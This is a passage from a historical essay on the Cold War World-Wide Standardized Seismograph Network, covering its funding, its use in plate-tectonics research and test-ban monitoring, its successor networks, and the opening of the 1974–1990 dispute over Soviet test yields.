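The Survey published its specifications in November 1960 and awarded the contract early in 1961. Most accounts name the Survey's laboratory in Albuquerque, New Mexico, as the first station, and Glover dates its opening to 3 October 1961. But Glover gives September dates for the stations at Florissant in Missouri, Ogdensburg in New Jersey, and Dallas. These may have been observatories that were already recording when the new equipment arrived.

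The network then grew quickly, to 90 stations by the end of 1963 (89 by the Charles Darwin Foundation's count) and 117 by the end of 1967. The Survey mainly chose institutions that already had a lasting interest in seismology or seemed likely to develop a research program. It chose other sites for their location or low background noise. By the end of 1963 the network had stations in Addis Ababa, in La Paz and at the South Pole, and several within useful range of Soviet and Chinese territory, including those at Quetta and Lahore in Pakistan, Shillong in India, Shiraz in Iran, and Seoul.

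The National Academies say the Survey originally established 123 stations in the network, while other accounts say 121. The two totals may come from stopping the count at different dates. Glover's table gives opening dates for nearly all the stations, including some that replaced older ones nearby. Of these dates, 117 fall before the end of 1967, which matches the usual figure. The running total reaches 121 in September 1972, when Danmarkshavn in Greenland opened, and 123 a year later, when Brasília and Missoula, Montana, opened on the same day. Some stations had closed by then, so neither total is the number that ran at once. About 107 were still recording by 1983.

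Large parts of the map stayed empty:

- The Soviet Union and its allies declined an invitation to take part.
- China and France were developing nuclear weapons and wanted to keep the option of testing them. The French-speaking countries of Africa also stayed out, probably under French influence.
- Canada had a standard network of its own, whose records the American center also copied and sold.

There were small exceptions. Glover lists a station at Lormes in central France from 1966 and one at Copper Mine in the Canadian Arctic from 1963. Copper Mine also appears in the list of Canada's own network.

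The Soviet government wanted the data without the obligations that came with an American gift. In 1961 a scientist at the Institute of Physics of the Earth in Moscow suggested to Maurice Ewing, the head of the Lamont observatory, that their two institutions exchange seismographs as equals. The Soviet Union also built its own network of 168 stations, with the Kirnos seismograph as the standard instrument. The lack of Soviet stations in the American network did limited harm, because P waves from an explosion arrive strongly at stations more than about 2,000 kilometres away. The main loss was small explosions, whose waves could fade into the noise before reaching a station outside the country.

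### Who paid

By 1967 the instruments, photographic equipment, installation, general maintenance and repairs had cost about $18 million. The National Academies divide it as follows:

| Source of money | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vela Uniform | About $9 million | 49% |
| US institutions | More than $2.7 million | 15% |
| Foreign scientific organizations | Perhaps more than $6.5 million | 36% |

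This works out to about $155,000 per station. The $9 million from Vela Uniform equaled roughly 4 percent of the $202 million that the National Research Council gives for all spending on seismology before 1970. Running the network cost less than $1 million a year.

Foreign host institutions paid for more than a third of the network, though it is sometimes described as a gift from the United States. In most countries, their staff also changed the paper, ran the darkroom and mailed the records.

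### What the host countries were told

Historians who have studied the network from Denmark conclude that the United States did not tell participating countries the full surveillance purpose of the network. American officials presented it as a way to advance basic seismology. A newsletter sent to institutions around the world promoted the network's benefits, and every issue included a map of the stations. The map was blank across the Soviet Union, which suggested to readers that the Soviet government had chosen not to help science.

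The connection with test monitoring was nevertheless on the public record in the United States. In 1960 Carl Romney and Carlton Beyer published a notice in *Science* offering US aid to stations that joined a global standardized network. The ARPA symposium that October also covered the network, and the title of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's 1961 hearings linked Project Vela to the test-ban negotiations. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that in July 1962 Arthur Dean, the US ambassador to the Geneva talks, reportedly said at the airport there that stations inside the Soviet Union might be unnecessary if non-nuclear countries cooperated. Washington sent him a reminder of the official position the same day. DARPA's *Vela*, a page in the agency's history, now describes the network as a means of detecting underground nuclear tests.

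The purpose was therefore public, but a host institution had to look for it. A seismologist in Washington or London could easily have known, while a university in Bolivia or Ethiopia was less likely to have read a congressional hearing before accepting the instruments. Officials' candor is better judged by what they tell a partner than by what they publish at home.

Denmark's case shows that some host countries understood very well that the network was not only for studying earthquakes. Denmark ran the seismic stations in Greenland, which has few earthquakes of its own and is therefore a good place to detect explosions. Aarhus University describes the small Danish seismic office as the point of contact between Danish seismologists and the American military and its scientists. In the early 1960s, Danish scientists offered to run a station connecting the American and Soviet networks. Their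 Foreign Ministry, which wanted to promote nuclear disarmament independently of the United States, fully agreed.

The network's records were more open than its purpose. The center copied complete days of recordings from every instrument, so buyers did not have to trust an official to select the relevant events. Station hosts and outsiders could order the same film, and each sheet included a pulse that let them calibrate the record themselves. Seismologists needed all of this to check a statement about a Soviet test, but they could do so without knowing why ARPA had paid for the network.

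The reticence disadvantaged the host institutions. By accepting the instruments, they were helping one superpower watch another, and they may have wanted to consult their governments first, as the Danes did, or to ask for something in return. They also had no say in how AFTAC combined their records with its classified data.

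## What researchers did with the records, 1963–1975

Nearly all the seismic events the standard stations recorded were earthquakes, and by the mid-1960s seismologists were using the film to study how the ground moves during them. This work helped show that the Earth's surface consists of moving plates. Much of it relied on the direction of the first P-wave movement, the measurement the Geneva delegates had chosen for identifying explosions.

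### How to find a fault from first motions

With first motions from many stations, a seismologist can work out which way an earthquake's fault ran and how its two sides slipped. Seismologists call the result a focal mechanism. Sykes (1967), in *Mechanism of Earthquakes and Nature of Faulting on the Mid-Oceanic Ridges*, went through these steps for each earthquake:

1. Read the first movement of the P wave on each station's vertical record. Up means a push away from the earthquake, and down means a pull toward it.
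2. Work out the direction in which the wave left the earthquake, as a compass bearing and a steepness. Published tables give the steepness for a station at any distance.
3. Imagine a small sphere around the earthquake and mark the point where each wave passed through it, with a filled dot for a push and an open one for a pull. Sykes drew the lower half of the sphere as a flat circle. A wave heading straight down falls at the center, and one heading out horizontally falls on the rim.
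4. Find two planes at right angles that pass through the center and divide the dots into four quarters, with pushes and pulls alternating.
5. Choose which plane is the fault. Slip on either one would produce the same first motions, so this takes other evidence, such as the line of a known fault.
6. Read the direction of slip. On each side of the fault, the ground moved toward the quarter with the pushes.

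Suppose stations to the northeast and southwest record pushes, while those to the northwest and southeast record pulls. This pattern would fit either a vertical east–west fault whose north side slipped east or a vertical north–south fault whose east side slipped north.

The method fails if too many first motions are wrong. In many earlier studies, 15 to 20 percent of the readings fell in the wrong quarter, compared with fewer than 1 percent in Sykes's study. The National Academies describe a similar drop, from about 20 percent, for WWSSN data in general. An earthquake with 50 readings would have roughly eight to ten wrong readings at the earlier rates and usually none at Sykes's rate.

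Better instruments explain part of the improvement. The long-period seismographs often showed a clear first movement where the short-period ones did not. At Arequipa in Peru, the first movement from a Pacific earthquake on 7 March 1963 was uncertain on the short-period record but plainly upward on the long-period one. But uniform instruments did not guarantee consistent readings. Stauder and Bollinger, two seismologists at Saint Louis University, had already studied seven of Sykes's earthquakes with data from the standard stations and others, and between 5 and 30 percent of their P-wave readings were inconsistent.

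Sykes read every record himself and relied mostly on the long-period ones. He could not have worked from bulletins, which listed each station's own readings, because an entry of "up" could mean either a sharp movement or a guess.

Comparing so many records also exposed faulty stations. Readings from four stations repeatedly conflicted with those from nearby stations, both in this study and in another of the southwest Pacific. The network's data center confirmed that three had been recording pushes as pulls, and technicians corrected them on maintenance visits. Sykes's experience suggests that, with records from enough nearby stations, seismologists could also detect, at least at one station, the deliberate wire-switching that Western delegates at Geneva had feared.

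### Two explanations with opposite predictions

Mid-ocean ridges are undersea mountain chains, and one of them runs down the middle of the Atlantic. Long, straight breaks in the seafloor called fracture zones cut across it. At each one, the crest stops and starts again farther east or west. Near the equator, these offsets add up to almost 35 degrees of longitude.

One explanation was that faults had cut a once-unbroken ridge into segments and carried them apart. In 1965 the Canadian geophysicist J. Tuzo Wilson proposed that the segments had instead formed where they are now, with new sea floor spreading away from each in both directions. Between two segments, sea floor moving east from one slides past sea floor moving west from the other, along what Wilson called a transform fault.

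The two explanations predict slip in opposite directions. The table is for an east–west fracture zone where the southern segment of the ridge lies farther east, as in the equatorial Atlantic.

| | Broken ridge | Transform fault |
|---|---|---|
| Movement of the north side, relative to the south | West | East |
| First motion at stations to the northeast and southwest | Pull | Push |
| First motion at stations to the northwest and southeast | Push | Pull |
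| Where earthquakes should occur | Along the whole fracture zone | Almost only between the two segments |

Sykes analyzed 17 earthquakes from 1962 to 1966, using records from about 170 stations in the American and Canadian networks and a group that worked with Lamont. Ten of the earthquakes were on fracture zones, and the slip in all ten matched Wilson's prediction. If the directions had been random, the chance of all ten matching would have been about one in a thousand. One of the ten, in the southeast Pacific, was too small and remote for a full solution, so Sykes had to assume that the slip followed the fracture zone. Without that earthquake, the chance is about one in 500.

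If a systematic error had led Sykes to reverse every direction, all ten earthquakes would have supported the wrong explanation. He therefore checked how well first motions had worked for earthquakes on land, where people could see or survey the slip. First motions had given the right direction for several large ones, including a 1954 earthquake in Nevada that Carl Romney had studied.

An Atlantic earthquake near 35° north, where the ridge steps the other way, provided a further test. Nearly all its first motions were the opposite of those farther south, as Wilson's explanation required. Stauder and Bollinger could not have made this comparison from their results because the ridge earthquakes they had analyzed all slipped in the same sense. They had also apparently not noticed that these earthquakes lay on fracture zones.

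Sykes still needed other evidence to choose the fault plane. One of the two possible planes always ran close to the line of the fracture zone, and rocks dredged from such zones showed signs of intense shearing. The earthquake locations also supported Wilson's hypothesis, because nearly all of them were between the two ridge segments and they stopped abruptly at the crests.

*Seismology and the New Global Tectonics* (Isacks, Oliver and Sykes, 1968) described the result as "a yes-or-no answer" from data analysis. Magnetic surveys at sea had already provided strong evidence of sea-floor spreading by finding stripes in the ocean floor that matched past reversals of the Earth's magnetic field, so the result did not establish spreading by itself.

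### Where the sea floor goes

If new sea floor forms at the ridges, old sea floor must disappear somewhere else, unless the Earth is growing. Isacks and colleagues argued that it sinks at island arcs, the curved chains of islands beside deep ocean trenches. In their model, a plate about 100 kilometres thick bends downward at the trench and slides into the Earth. The focal mechanisms differed from one part of an arc to another in a way that fitted this:

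- Under the landward side of the trench, one side of the fault rides up over the other, as it should where two plates converge.
- On the seaward side, the crust stretches, like the top of a bending board.
- In several arcs, compression in the deeper earthquakes tends to run along the slope of the sinking plate. The deepest of these earthquakes are about 700 kilometres down.

Isacks and colleagues gathered about a hundred focal mechanisms from around the world. The mechanisms agreed well with the motions that the geophysicist Xavier Le Pichon had calculated for six rigid plates. Le Pichon had used magnetic and topographic data from places where plates separate, so the mechanisms from island arcs tested his model in places he had not used to build it.

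The new records also overturned an earlier result. In 1957 J. H. Hodgson had concluded that faults in island arcs mostly slip sideways, which is inconsistent with a sinking plate. Isacks and colleagues attributed his conclusion to unreliable focal mechanisms. Sykes had noted that poor readings and poorly distributed stations can make the slip look more sideways than it is.

Data from the standard stations showed much of the worldwide pattern, but some of the best evidence for sinking plates came from regional work. Near Fiji and Tonga, Oliver and Isacks studied waves from deep earthquakes, comparing those that traveled along the earthquake zone with those that traveled outside it. The waves inside the zone moved faster and lost less energy, as expected in a slab of colder, stronger rock. Isacks also had records from a new regional network of stations.

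Isacks and colleagues admitted that they strongly favored the new theory, and they included a section on possible evidence against it. They found no serious obstacle but could not easily explain a deep earthquake under Spain or occasional large earthquakes in places such as the St. Lawrence Valley, outside the main belts. Charles Richter, who devised the first magnitude scale, replied the next year in *Comments on paper by B. Isacks, J. Oliver, and L. R. Sykes* (1969). He praised the survey but thought that Japan and the Alpide belt, the chain of mountains from the Mediterranean to Southeast Asia, raised significant questions.

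Uniform instruments also let researchers treat the network as a single instrument. After a great earthquake, the entire Earth vibrates like a bell in many patterns, some of which take more than 20 minutes to repeat. A standard seismograph recorded such slow motion poorly. According to the National Academies, researchers who combined records from many stations raised the number of observed patterns to more than a thousand. Researchers can use the frequencies of these patterns to work out how the Earth's density and stiffness change with depth.

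### Better locations

The National Academies report that during the 1960s the number of earthquakes seismologists routinely located, and the precision of those locations, rose by a factor of three to five. Broad scatters of dots on the map became narrow belts. Some of the active zones Sykes mapped along the ridges were less than 20 kilometres wide.

The standard stations deserve only part of the credit. Husebye and Bungum (1970) counted about 1,100 conventional stations worldwide, which made roughly a million records a year. The WWSSN had about a tenth of the stations and, if both counts treat a record as one sheet, produced somewhat more than a fifth of the records. Seismologists were also using computers to recalculate the locations of past earthquakes, as Sykes did for those of 1955 to 1965.

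Dahlman (1971) pointed out that a map of earthquakes reflects the position and sensitivity of the stations as well as the earthquakes. He showed about 250 events from 1970 that Scandinavian and Canadian stations had located but that were missing from the US government's lists. This matters for test monitoring because an area that looks quiet on the map may just be far from a good station.

The sinking plates also caused errors in locating earthquakes and explosions. Waves that travel along a cold, sinking plate arrive early, which shifted the calculated position of the source because seismologists had assumed that waves take the same time to cover a given distance in any direction. Long Shot, the 1965 explosion in the Aleutians, helped reveal the effect because its time and place were known.

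### Money, instruments or access?

The National Research Council's *Responsibilities and Requirements of a Growing Science* (1969) says that much of seismology's growth was "spurred and underwritten" by Vela Uniform. It also credits oil exploration, the general expansion of science after the Second World War, and the International Geophysical Year of 1957–1958, a worldwide research program. Lamont had installed long-period seismographs in widely separated places for that program before Vela began. The report's committee had ARPA as a sponsor and was arguing for continued support, so it had some reason to praise government funding.

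*A decade of international cooperation brings a standard seismic point of view* (1971) reports that the network had 115 stations in 61 countries and territories, at sites that included an Italian castle, an Icelandic police station and an abandoned Australian gold mine. According to the National Academies, the network stimulated research at a number of institutions that had lacked modern equipment, and American and foreign researchers used it more than any other seismological network. The station count does not show how many seismologists the field gained or how many of them owed their training to the network.

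The research needed Vela Uniform's money, which paid for much of the network and part of Sykes's 1967 study. But the amount ARPA spent on equipment is a poor guide to how much other scientists gained from it. Husebye and Bungum judged in 1970 that the large arrays contributed only a modest amount of data compared with ordinary stations. This does not mean ARPA's arrays failed, because their purpose was to detect weak explosions.

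Access to the records contributed to some results in ways that money and uniform instruments do not explain. Sykes called the availability of records an important factor in his work, and his low error rate depended on reading them himself. But he was unusually well placed to get them because he worked at Lamont for the government agency that ran the network, so the Saint Louis study is better evidence that other universities could use the data.

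Open records also let researchers check one another. Sykes compared his solutions for seven earthquakes with those of Stauder and Bollinger, and six agreed to within about 15 degrees. The seventh differed because a small foreshock had come a few seconds before the main earthquake, as another seismologist, Stefánsson, had explained. The analysis that allowed for the foreshock agreed closely with Sykes's.

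The Soviet Union offers a rough comparison. Richards and Zavales say that, like the United States, it began new efforts in instruments and research around 1960. It had government money and a standard network of 168 stations with uniform instruments, but apparently no service that sold copies of the records to anyone who asked.

One of the earthquakes Sykes studied struck the Laptev Sea, off northern Siberia. Soviet stations would have been especially useful there, but his records came from the American, Canadian and Lamont groups. He found that the crust was stretching, whereas the Soviet seismologists Lazareva and Misharina had found mostly sideways slip in the same region. Sykes criticized their spread of stations and the number of inconsistent readings, but conceded that settling the question would require more high-quality solutions. Misharina had also studied earthquakes on the Atlantic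 ridge, mostly from bulletins rather than the original records.

The comparison cannot isolate the effect of open access, because Soviet and American science differed in many other ways. Some Soviet records may also have reached foreigners through private exchanges. China eventually shared its records, and by 1983 NOAA, the US agency that then ran the data center, could supply records from a Chinese network.

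Most likely, the money made the growth possible, the uniform instruments made the records worth comparing, and the film service determined how many people could take part.

### From earthquakes to explosions

Isacks and colleagues expected their work to help distinguish earthquakes from underground explosions, which they called seismology's chief political problem. More accurate locations help because many earthquakes happen beneath the sea or at depths where nobody could place a bomb. Seismologists can also use the worldwide pattern of focal mechanisms to judge what kind of earthquake to expect in a given place.

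The pattern also revealed a weakness in the Geneva delegates' first-motion test. Distant stations receive only the P waves that left the source steeply downward, which plot near the center of Sykes's circle. If one side of a fault rides up over the other, those waves can all begin with a push, as they would from an explosion. Sykes found pushes at the more distant stations for one such earthquake on the Macquarie ridge, south of New Zealand. These earthquakes are common in island arcs, including the Soviet Kuril Islands, so a network of distant stations could not have relied on first motions alone to tell them from explosions.

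Focal mechanisms were also little help with small events. Sykes needed earthquakes of about magnitude 6, but by the 1959 formulas a five-kiloton explosion had a magnitude of only about 4.3 to 4.7. Earthquake research helped monitoring more by training seismologists. They learned to judge a doubtful first motion, recognize a faulty station, and separate the effects of the source from those of the rock the waves passed through, which are the same skills needed to judge an official claim about an explosion.

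Some researchers worked on both basic geophysics and test monitoring. Sykes told Columbia University that he and several colleagues went on to improve the monitoring of Russian and later Chinese explosions. According to Princeton University (2026), Paul Richards, who has worked at Lamont since 1971, combined basic geophysics with treaty monitoring throughout his career.

Seismologists could also earn a living whether or not governments agreed on a test ban. Universities employed them to study the Earth, and engineers needed their advice on earthquake-resistant buildings. The oil industry was the largest employer. The National Research Council estimated that American companies had about 3,000 people with degrees working on exploration and development, and that seismic work accounted for most of the cost.

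Many university researchers held permanent jobs but paid for their research with Vela contracts, so they were less secure than their jobs suggested. By 1969 the program was cutting its support for basic research, and the National Research Council warned that the country could lose the trained people it had gained.

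## The end of military funding and the networks that followed, 1967–2026

ARPA, which had created the standard network, stopped funding it when the fiscal year ended in June 1967. The network had only just reached its full size. Officials had planned for the Commerce Department, whose Coast and Geodetic Survey ran the stations, to take over the cost, but the plan stalled in Congress. That same year, Sykes published the study of ocean ridges that the network's film had made possible. A panel of seismologists described what followed the loss of funding in the National Academy of Sciences' *Global Earthquake Monitoring* (1977).

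### Ten years of temporary money

Before 1967 the network cost less than $1 million a year to run. It then nearly failed, according to the panel's chapter on the network, published by the National Academies. The National Science Foundation rescued the foreign stations with $283,500 a year. The Survey's parent agency spent a comparable amount on 31 stations run by American agencies, and some local institutions paid part of their own costs. The two federal contributions totaled roughly $570,000.

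The agencies saved money mainly by cutting maintenance. Technicians had previously visited each station about once a year, but when the panel wrote its report, 75 percent of the stations had gone five years without a visit. The panel was surprised that the network still worked at all, and said the quality of the records was beginning to decline.

This kind of neglect was hard for users to detect, because a station with a drifting instrument still sent in records that looked normal. The daily calibration pulse helped, but it came from the station's own equipment, which could drift too. The technicians' visits had provided a fuller check. For anyone measuring the magnitude of a Soviet test, a doubtful calibration was worse than a missing record, because it could cause an error that went unnoticed.

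The Geological Survey (USGS), part of the Interior Department, took over the stations in 1973, though some accounts put it a year earlier or later. NOAA, the successor to the Coast and Geodetic Survey's parent agency, kept the copying center. The USGS also took over the $283,500 from NSF, keeping $184,100 for the foreign stations and passing $99,400 to NOAA for the film service. Divided among about 85 or 90 foreign stations, the USGS share came to roughly $2,100 each, which might cover photographic paper and postage but not regular visits from an American technician.

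The USGS then tried twice to get a budget of its own for the network:

- For fiscal 1976, the Interior Department removed the request.
- For fiscal 1977, the department gave it high priority, but the Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget, took it out.

The film service had more secure funding. NSF was reducing its share to $60,000 in 1977 and nothing in 1978, but NOAA agreed to pay the full cost from then on. Outsiders could therefore count on getting copies of the records, although there was still no secure budget for ensuring the records' quality.

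The panel asked for at least $860,000 a year for operation, maintenance, some upgrading and data services. Prices had risen by about 70 percent since 1967, so this was worth only about $500,000 in 1967 dollars. The panel also considered closing the least useful stations, but decided that each cost so little that its contribution to worldwide coverage justified keeping it open.

### Why nobody took over

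Lack of money for seismology was not the reason ARPA stopped funding the network. ARPA's budget for seismic research and array development was $11 million in 1977, according to the National Research Council. The panel's request would have taken about 8 percent of that. Even in 1979, when the budget reached its low of $8 million, the network would have needed only about a tenth of it.

The more likely explanation is that running a finished network was not ARPA's job. ARPA existed to develop new technology, and the standard stations had been deliberately conventional from the start. AFTAC did operate monitoring stations, but it had its own classified system and did not depend on film that arrived weeks late.

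The civilian agencies also had reasons to hold back. NSF mostly paid for research projects with an end date, while a seismograph has to run for decades. The Interior Department was responsible for American land and resources, but most of the stations were abroad. The benefits were spread among universities, earthquake engineers, foreign governments and arms-control specialists, so no single agency gained enough to want to pay for the whole network. Each could also hope that another would pay first. NSF's grants kept the network running, but they may have made it easier for the agencies to wait, because there was no shutdown to force a decision.

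The network survived partly because staff at the host institutions kept doing the daily work, which the American budget never covered. By the end of fiscal 1976, NSF had spent only about $2.5 million over roughly nine years to keep more than a hundred observatories in one system.

### The first digital stations

ARPA continued to fund new kinds of station. USGS's *Albuquerque Seismological Laboratory* (2011) dates the agency's first digital seismographs to 1971, in a small network called High-Gain Long-Period, and says that ARPA funded these early digital systems. The new instruments were more than ten times as sensitive as the standard ones to waves with periods above 20 seconds. This mattered for test monitoring because an earthquake usually produces much stronger surface waves than an explosion with an equally large P wave. By measuring weaker surface waves, seismologists could identify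 smaller events as earthquakes or explosions.

Other digital stations followed, some with seismometers in boreholes, as the Berkner panel had suggested in 1959. The 1977 panel proposed combining 25 of the new installations with 15 very-long-period instruments and about 50 standard stations, which would get digital recorders. Only 13 standard stations got them.

A digital recorder measures the signal many times a second and stores each measurement as a number. Researchers no longer had to trace lines by hand before using a computer, and a copy was as good as the original. Digital recording could also capture weak and strong motion together. On photographic paper, the thickness of the line, perhaps a few tenths of a millimetre, limits the smallest visible movement, and the 30-centimetre width of the sheet limits the largest, so the range is less than about a thousand to one.

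### IRIS and the Global Seismographic Network

By the early 1980s the United States had an aging film network and several small digital ones that recorded different ranges of periods. Universities formed a consortium, the Incorporated Research Institutions for Seismology (IRIS), to replace these networks. *The Genesis of the Global Seismographic Network* (2019) dates IRIS to 1983, although most accounts give 1984, when it was formally established and joined NSF and the USGS in planning a new global network. The seismologists who used the data now had an organization that could ask for money on their behalf, which the standard network had never had.

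The 1984 plan for the Global Seismographic Network (GSN) called for about 100 stations that would send data in real time and record everything from motions lasting hours to vibrations of about ten cycles a second. According to IRIS's *2015 Review Global Seismographic Network* (2015), the plan required a range of more than 120 decibels between the weakest and strongest signals, or more than a million to one in ground motion.

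With so wide a range, GSN stations did not need the gap that the designers of the standard stations had left around the periods of ocean-wave noise. A GSN station records the noise along with everything else, and the user filters it out later by computer. During the great Japanese earthquake of March 2011, the first waves overwhelmed the sensitive seismometers at the GSN station at Matsushiro, less than about 450 kilometres from the fault, but a second type of sensor, made for strong shaking, recorded them in full. About three hours later, the most sensitive instrument clearly recorded surface waves from the earthquake after they had travelled the long way around the Earth.

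The GSN's builders reused sites and equipment from earlier networks, including a University of California network of very-long-period instruments that grew out of physicists' attempt to find out whether gravitational waves make the Earth vibrate. IRIS says the GSN has operated since 1988, while the USGS dates the first installations to 1991. By 2015 it had 153 stations, spaced about 20 degrees (2,200 kilometres) apart on land, but large parts of the oceans remained uncovered.

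Later networks also filled some of the blank areas on the old map. *Albuquerque Seismological Laboratory Strategic Vision* (Ringler, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) lists ten sites in China and eleven in Russia. IRIS had begun placing stations in the Soviet Union before the country collapsed.

The USGS ended support for the standard network in 1996, twenty-nine years after ARPA stopped paying for it. By then, many of its sites had become Global Seismographic Network (GSN) stations.

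### Rescuing the film

The old records remain the only worldwide evidence from standard instruments for most Cold War underground tests. *The Albuquerque Seismological Lab WWSSN Film Chip Preservation Project* reports that two almost complete sets of the film chips survive, one in Albuquerque and one at the Lamont observatory. The seismologist W. H. K. Lee began scanning the chips, starting with records of selected earthquakes and nuclear explosions and those from a few reference stations.

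Legacy Seismic Data counts 189,180 scans, about 5 percent of the 3.7 million chips. They include every available record from five stations: Albuquerque, Tucson, College in Alaska, Kipapa in Hawaii and San Juan in Puerto Rico. The scans have about 15 dots per millimetre of the original sheet, so each dot on a short-period record covers about a fifteenth of a second. Software can now turn the scanned lines into numbers.

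Lee's successors also scanned records that could be useful to climate researchers, because the ocean-wave noise that the network's designers tried to avoid contains information about storms from before the satellite era.

The chips end in mid-1978, so for later years researchers depend on microfiche, other film and surviving paper. The British Geological Survey has a complete set of microfiche from 1978 to 1990, and Tokyo's Earthquake Research Institute has 16,100 rolls of film from 1963 to 1988.

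### Who gets the data, and how fast

Three systems now record the seismic waves from a nuclear test, under different rules. The GSN makes its data public, the International Monitoring System (IMS) exists to verify the CTBT, and AFTAC's stations serve the US government.

| | GSN | IMS | AFTAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the recordings | Anyone | Governments that have signed the treaty, and some researchers and tsunami centers | The US government, with limited releases |
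| How fast | Continuously, in real time | Real time for governments from the main stations; researchers need approval first | Promptly within the government |
| Main purpose | Research, earthquake and tsunami warnings, test monitoring | Verifying the test ban | Monitoring foreign nuclear tests |

A GSN user pays nothing and needs no one's approval. Buyers in the 1960s waited weeks or months for film, but a graduate student can now look at the waves from an explosion on the day it happens. But users may have to identify themselves. EarthScope's *National Geophysical Facility Proposal Summary* (2025) describes a new security system that authenticates every interaction with the archive. This need not exclude anyone, but it does create a record of who asked for which data.

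The IMS has 50 primary seismic stations, which send data continuously to a center in Vienna, and 120 auxiliary ones, which send data on request. It also detects sound waves in the air and sea and samples the air for radioactive material. The center passes the data and its own lists of events to the signatory governments, which all have the same right to the data, even if they have no monitoring system of their own. A small country therefore no longer has to rely on Washington or Moscow to assess a suspicious event.

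People outside government have narrower access. A researcher can apply to the treaty organization and sign a contract that limits how the data can be used. Researchers can do good science under this contract, but it makes public disputes harder to settle because a critic who wants to repeat the analysis also needs permission. Tsunami warning centers receive some of the data immediately under separate agreements made in the years after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. The treaty leaves room for more openness, since it says that its provisions do not restrict the exchange of data for scientific purposes. A host country can also publish the data from its own stations.

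Some stations belong to both the open GSN and the treaty organization's network, the IMS. The USGS also lists the treaty organization among the users of GSN data. Anyone can get the shared stations' recordings through the GSN, whatever the treaty organization's rules on access. Outsiders lose more when they can't get data from IMS stations that are close to test sites and have no open equivalent.

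AFTAC publishes little of its own data, but it uses the open stations. Ringler and colleagues list AFTAC's explosion monitoring among the purposes of their laboratory's networks. AFTAC can therefore check an outsider's analysis of a GSN record, although outsiders cannot examine AFTAC's classified recordings.

Governments can also restrict data from stations that have nothing to do with any treaty. In *Szilard Prize Lecture*, Richards expected monitoring to improve as countries installed more instruments to study earthquake hazards, because stations within about 1,500 kilometres can detect smaller explosions than distant ones. But he warned that national restrictions on access to the data could limit this improvement.

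### Who pays in 2025 and 2026

The GSN's funding is more secure than the standard network's was after 1967. The USGS pays for its share of the stations through a separate line in its budget, and NSF pays for most of the rest. In November 2025 EarthScope counted 152 stations, 96 under the USGS and 43 under NSF. The Defense Department has also paid for extra sensors at GSN stations, which made it easier to distinguish explosions from earthquakes.

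Military and civilian roles have therefore partly reversed. In the 1960s, a military program paid for about half of a network whose records mainly benefited science. Two civilian agencies now pay for most of the GSN, which the Air Force uses to watch for explosions. This arrangement has lasted because the GSN also provides data for earthquake alerts and tsunami warnings, so members of Congress can defend its funding without mentioning a test ban.

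NSF's part looks secure for now. IRIS merged in 2023 with UNAVCO, a consortium for precise measurements of the Earth's surface, to form the EarthScope Consortium. In September 2025, NSF finalized an award to EarthScope of $200 million over five years to run a combined National Geophysical Facility. This averages $40 million a year, but the GSN gets only part of it, because the facility also runs more than 1,100 satellite-positioning stations across the Americas, lends portable instruments to researchers, maintains the data archive and trains students.

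The USGS's part depends on an annual contest between the White House and Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Geological Survey (USGS)* gives these figures for the agency's natural-hazards programs, which include the GSN:

| Fiscal year | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $198.6 million | Enacted |
| 2026 | $136.5 million | Requested by the administration |
| 2026 | $200.1 million | Enacted by Congress |

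Congress thus gave the programs $63.6 million more than the administration had requested. The request included money to operate GSN sites (U.S. Department of the Interior, 2025), so the gap does not mean that the administration wanted to close the GSN.

For fiscal 2027, the administration requested $892.7 million for the entire USGS, 37 percent below the previous year, according to the Congressional Research Service. The request still included a separate section for the GSN (U.S. Department of the Interior, 2026). In June 2026, the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026) reported that spending plans in Congress would keep funding for the separate Earthquake Hazards Program level at $95 million.

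The treaty organization's signatories pay annual dues, based on the United Nations scale, toward a budget that has been around $130 million a year. The United States pays the largest share, a little over a fifth, although it has never ratified the treaty. A change of policy by one government could therefore deprive the IMS of a large part of its funding. The GSN does not depend on foreign governments for money, but both of its main sponsors rely on the U.S. Congress for their budgets.

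Stations still risk staying open while their equipment decays. Ringler and colleagues list deferred maintenance among the basic tasks for 2026 to 2036, including work on old sensors and the digitizers that turn their signals into numbers. EarthScope values the instruments in its NSF facility at $85 million to $90 million and plans to spend about $4 million a year to maintain that capability. If all of that money went into replacements at current values, replacing all the instruments would take more than twenty years.

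## Did the Soviet Union exceed the 150-kiloton limit? The dispute of 1974–1990

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT) in Moscow on 3 July 1974, when the standard network depended on temporary grants. The treaty's 150-kiloton limit on underground weapon tests took effect in the spring of 1976. US officials soon began saying, first privately and later in public reports to Congress, that the Soviet Union was exceeding it. Seismologists outside the government, and some inside it, replied that the official method overestimated Soviet yields. By 1990 the evidence strongly favored these critics. The largest Soviet tests were close to 150 kilotons, although nobody could rule out that a few had exceeded the limit by about 10 percent.

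The 150-kiloton figure came from US officials, not seismologists. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon arrived in Moscow proposing 100. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, raised the figure after learning overnight that the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, insisted on at least 150. Stations outside the Soviet Union could easily detect and identify explosions of any of these sizes, so verifying the limit meant measuring yield. Because weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly, the two governments agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

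Much of the political history here comes from Gregory van der Vink and Christopher Paine, who both worked for parties to the dispute. Van der Vink was at IRIS, the seismologists' consortium, and had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's 1988 study of test-ban verification. Paine was at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations in Kazakhstan and had sued the US government for Soviet test data. Their facts are well documented, but they described officials' motives as opponents of those officials.

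Under the treaty's protocol, each country would give the other the yields of two tests from every geologically distinct testing area. These yields would have calibrated the seismic formula and offered a way to settle the dispute. But the exchange depended on ratification. President Carter put the treaty aside to pursue a complete ban, President Reagan opposed further limits on testing, and the Senate did not consent until September 1990. The governments exchanged the data in June 1988, before ratification but twelve years after the limit took effect.

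### From magnitude to yield

To estimate a yield, a seismologist first averages the P-wave magnitude, mb, over many stations, and then uses a formula of the form

M = A + B log q + bias correction

where M is the average magnitude and q is the yield in kilotons. The US government kept its values of the constants A and B secret, but it derived them from American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara.

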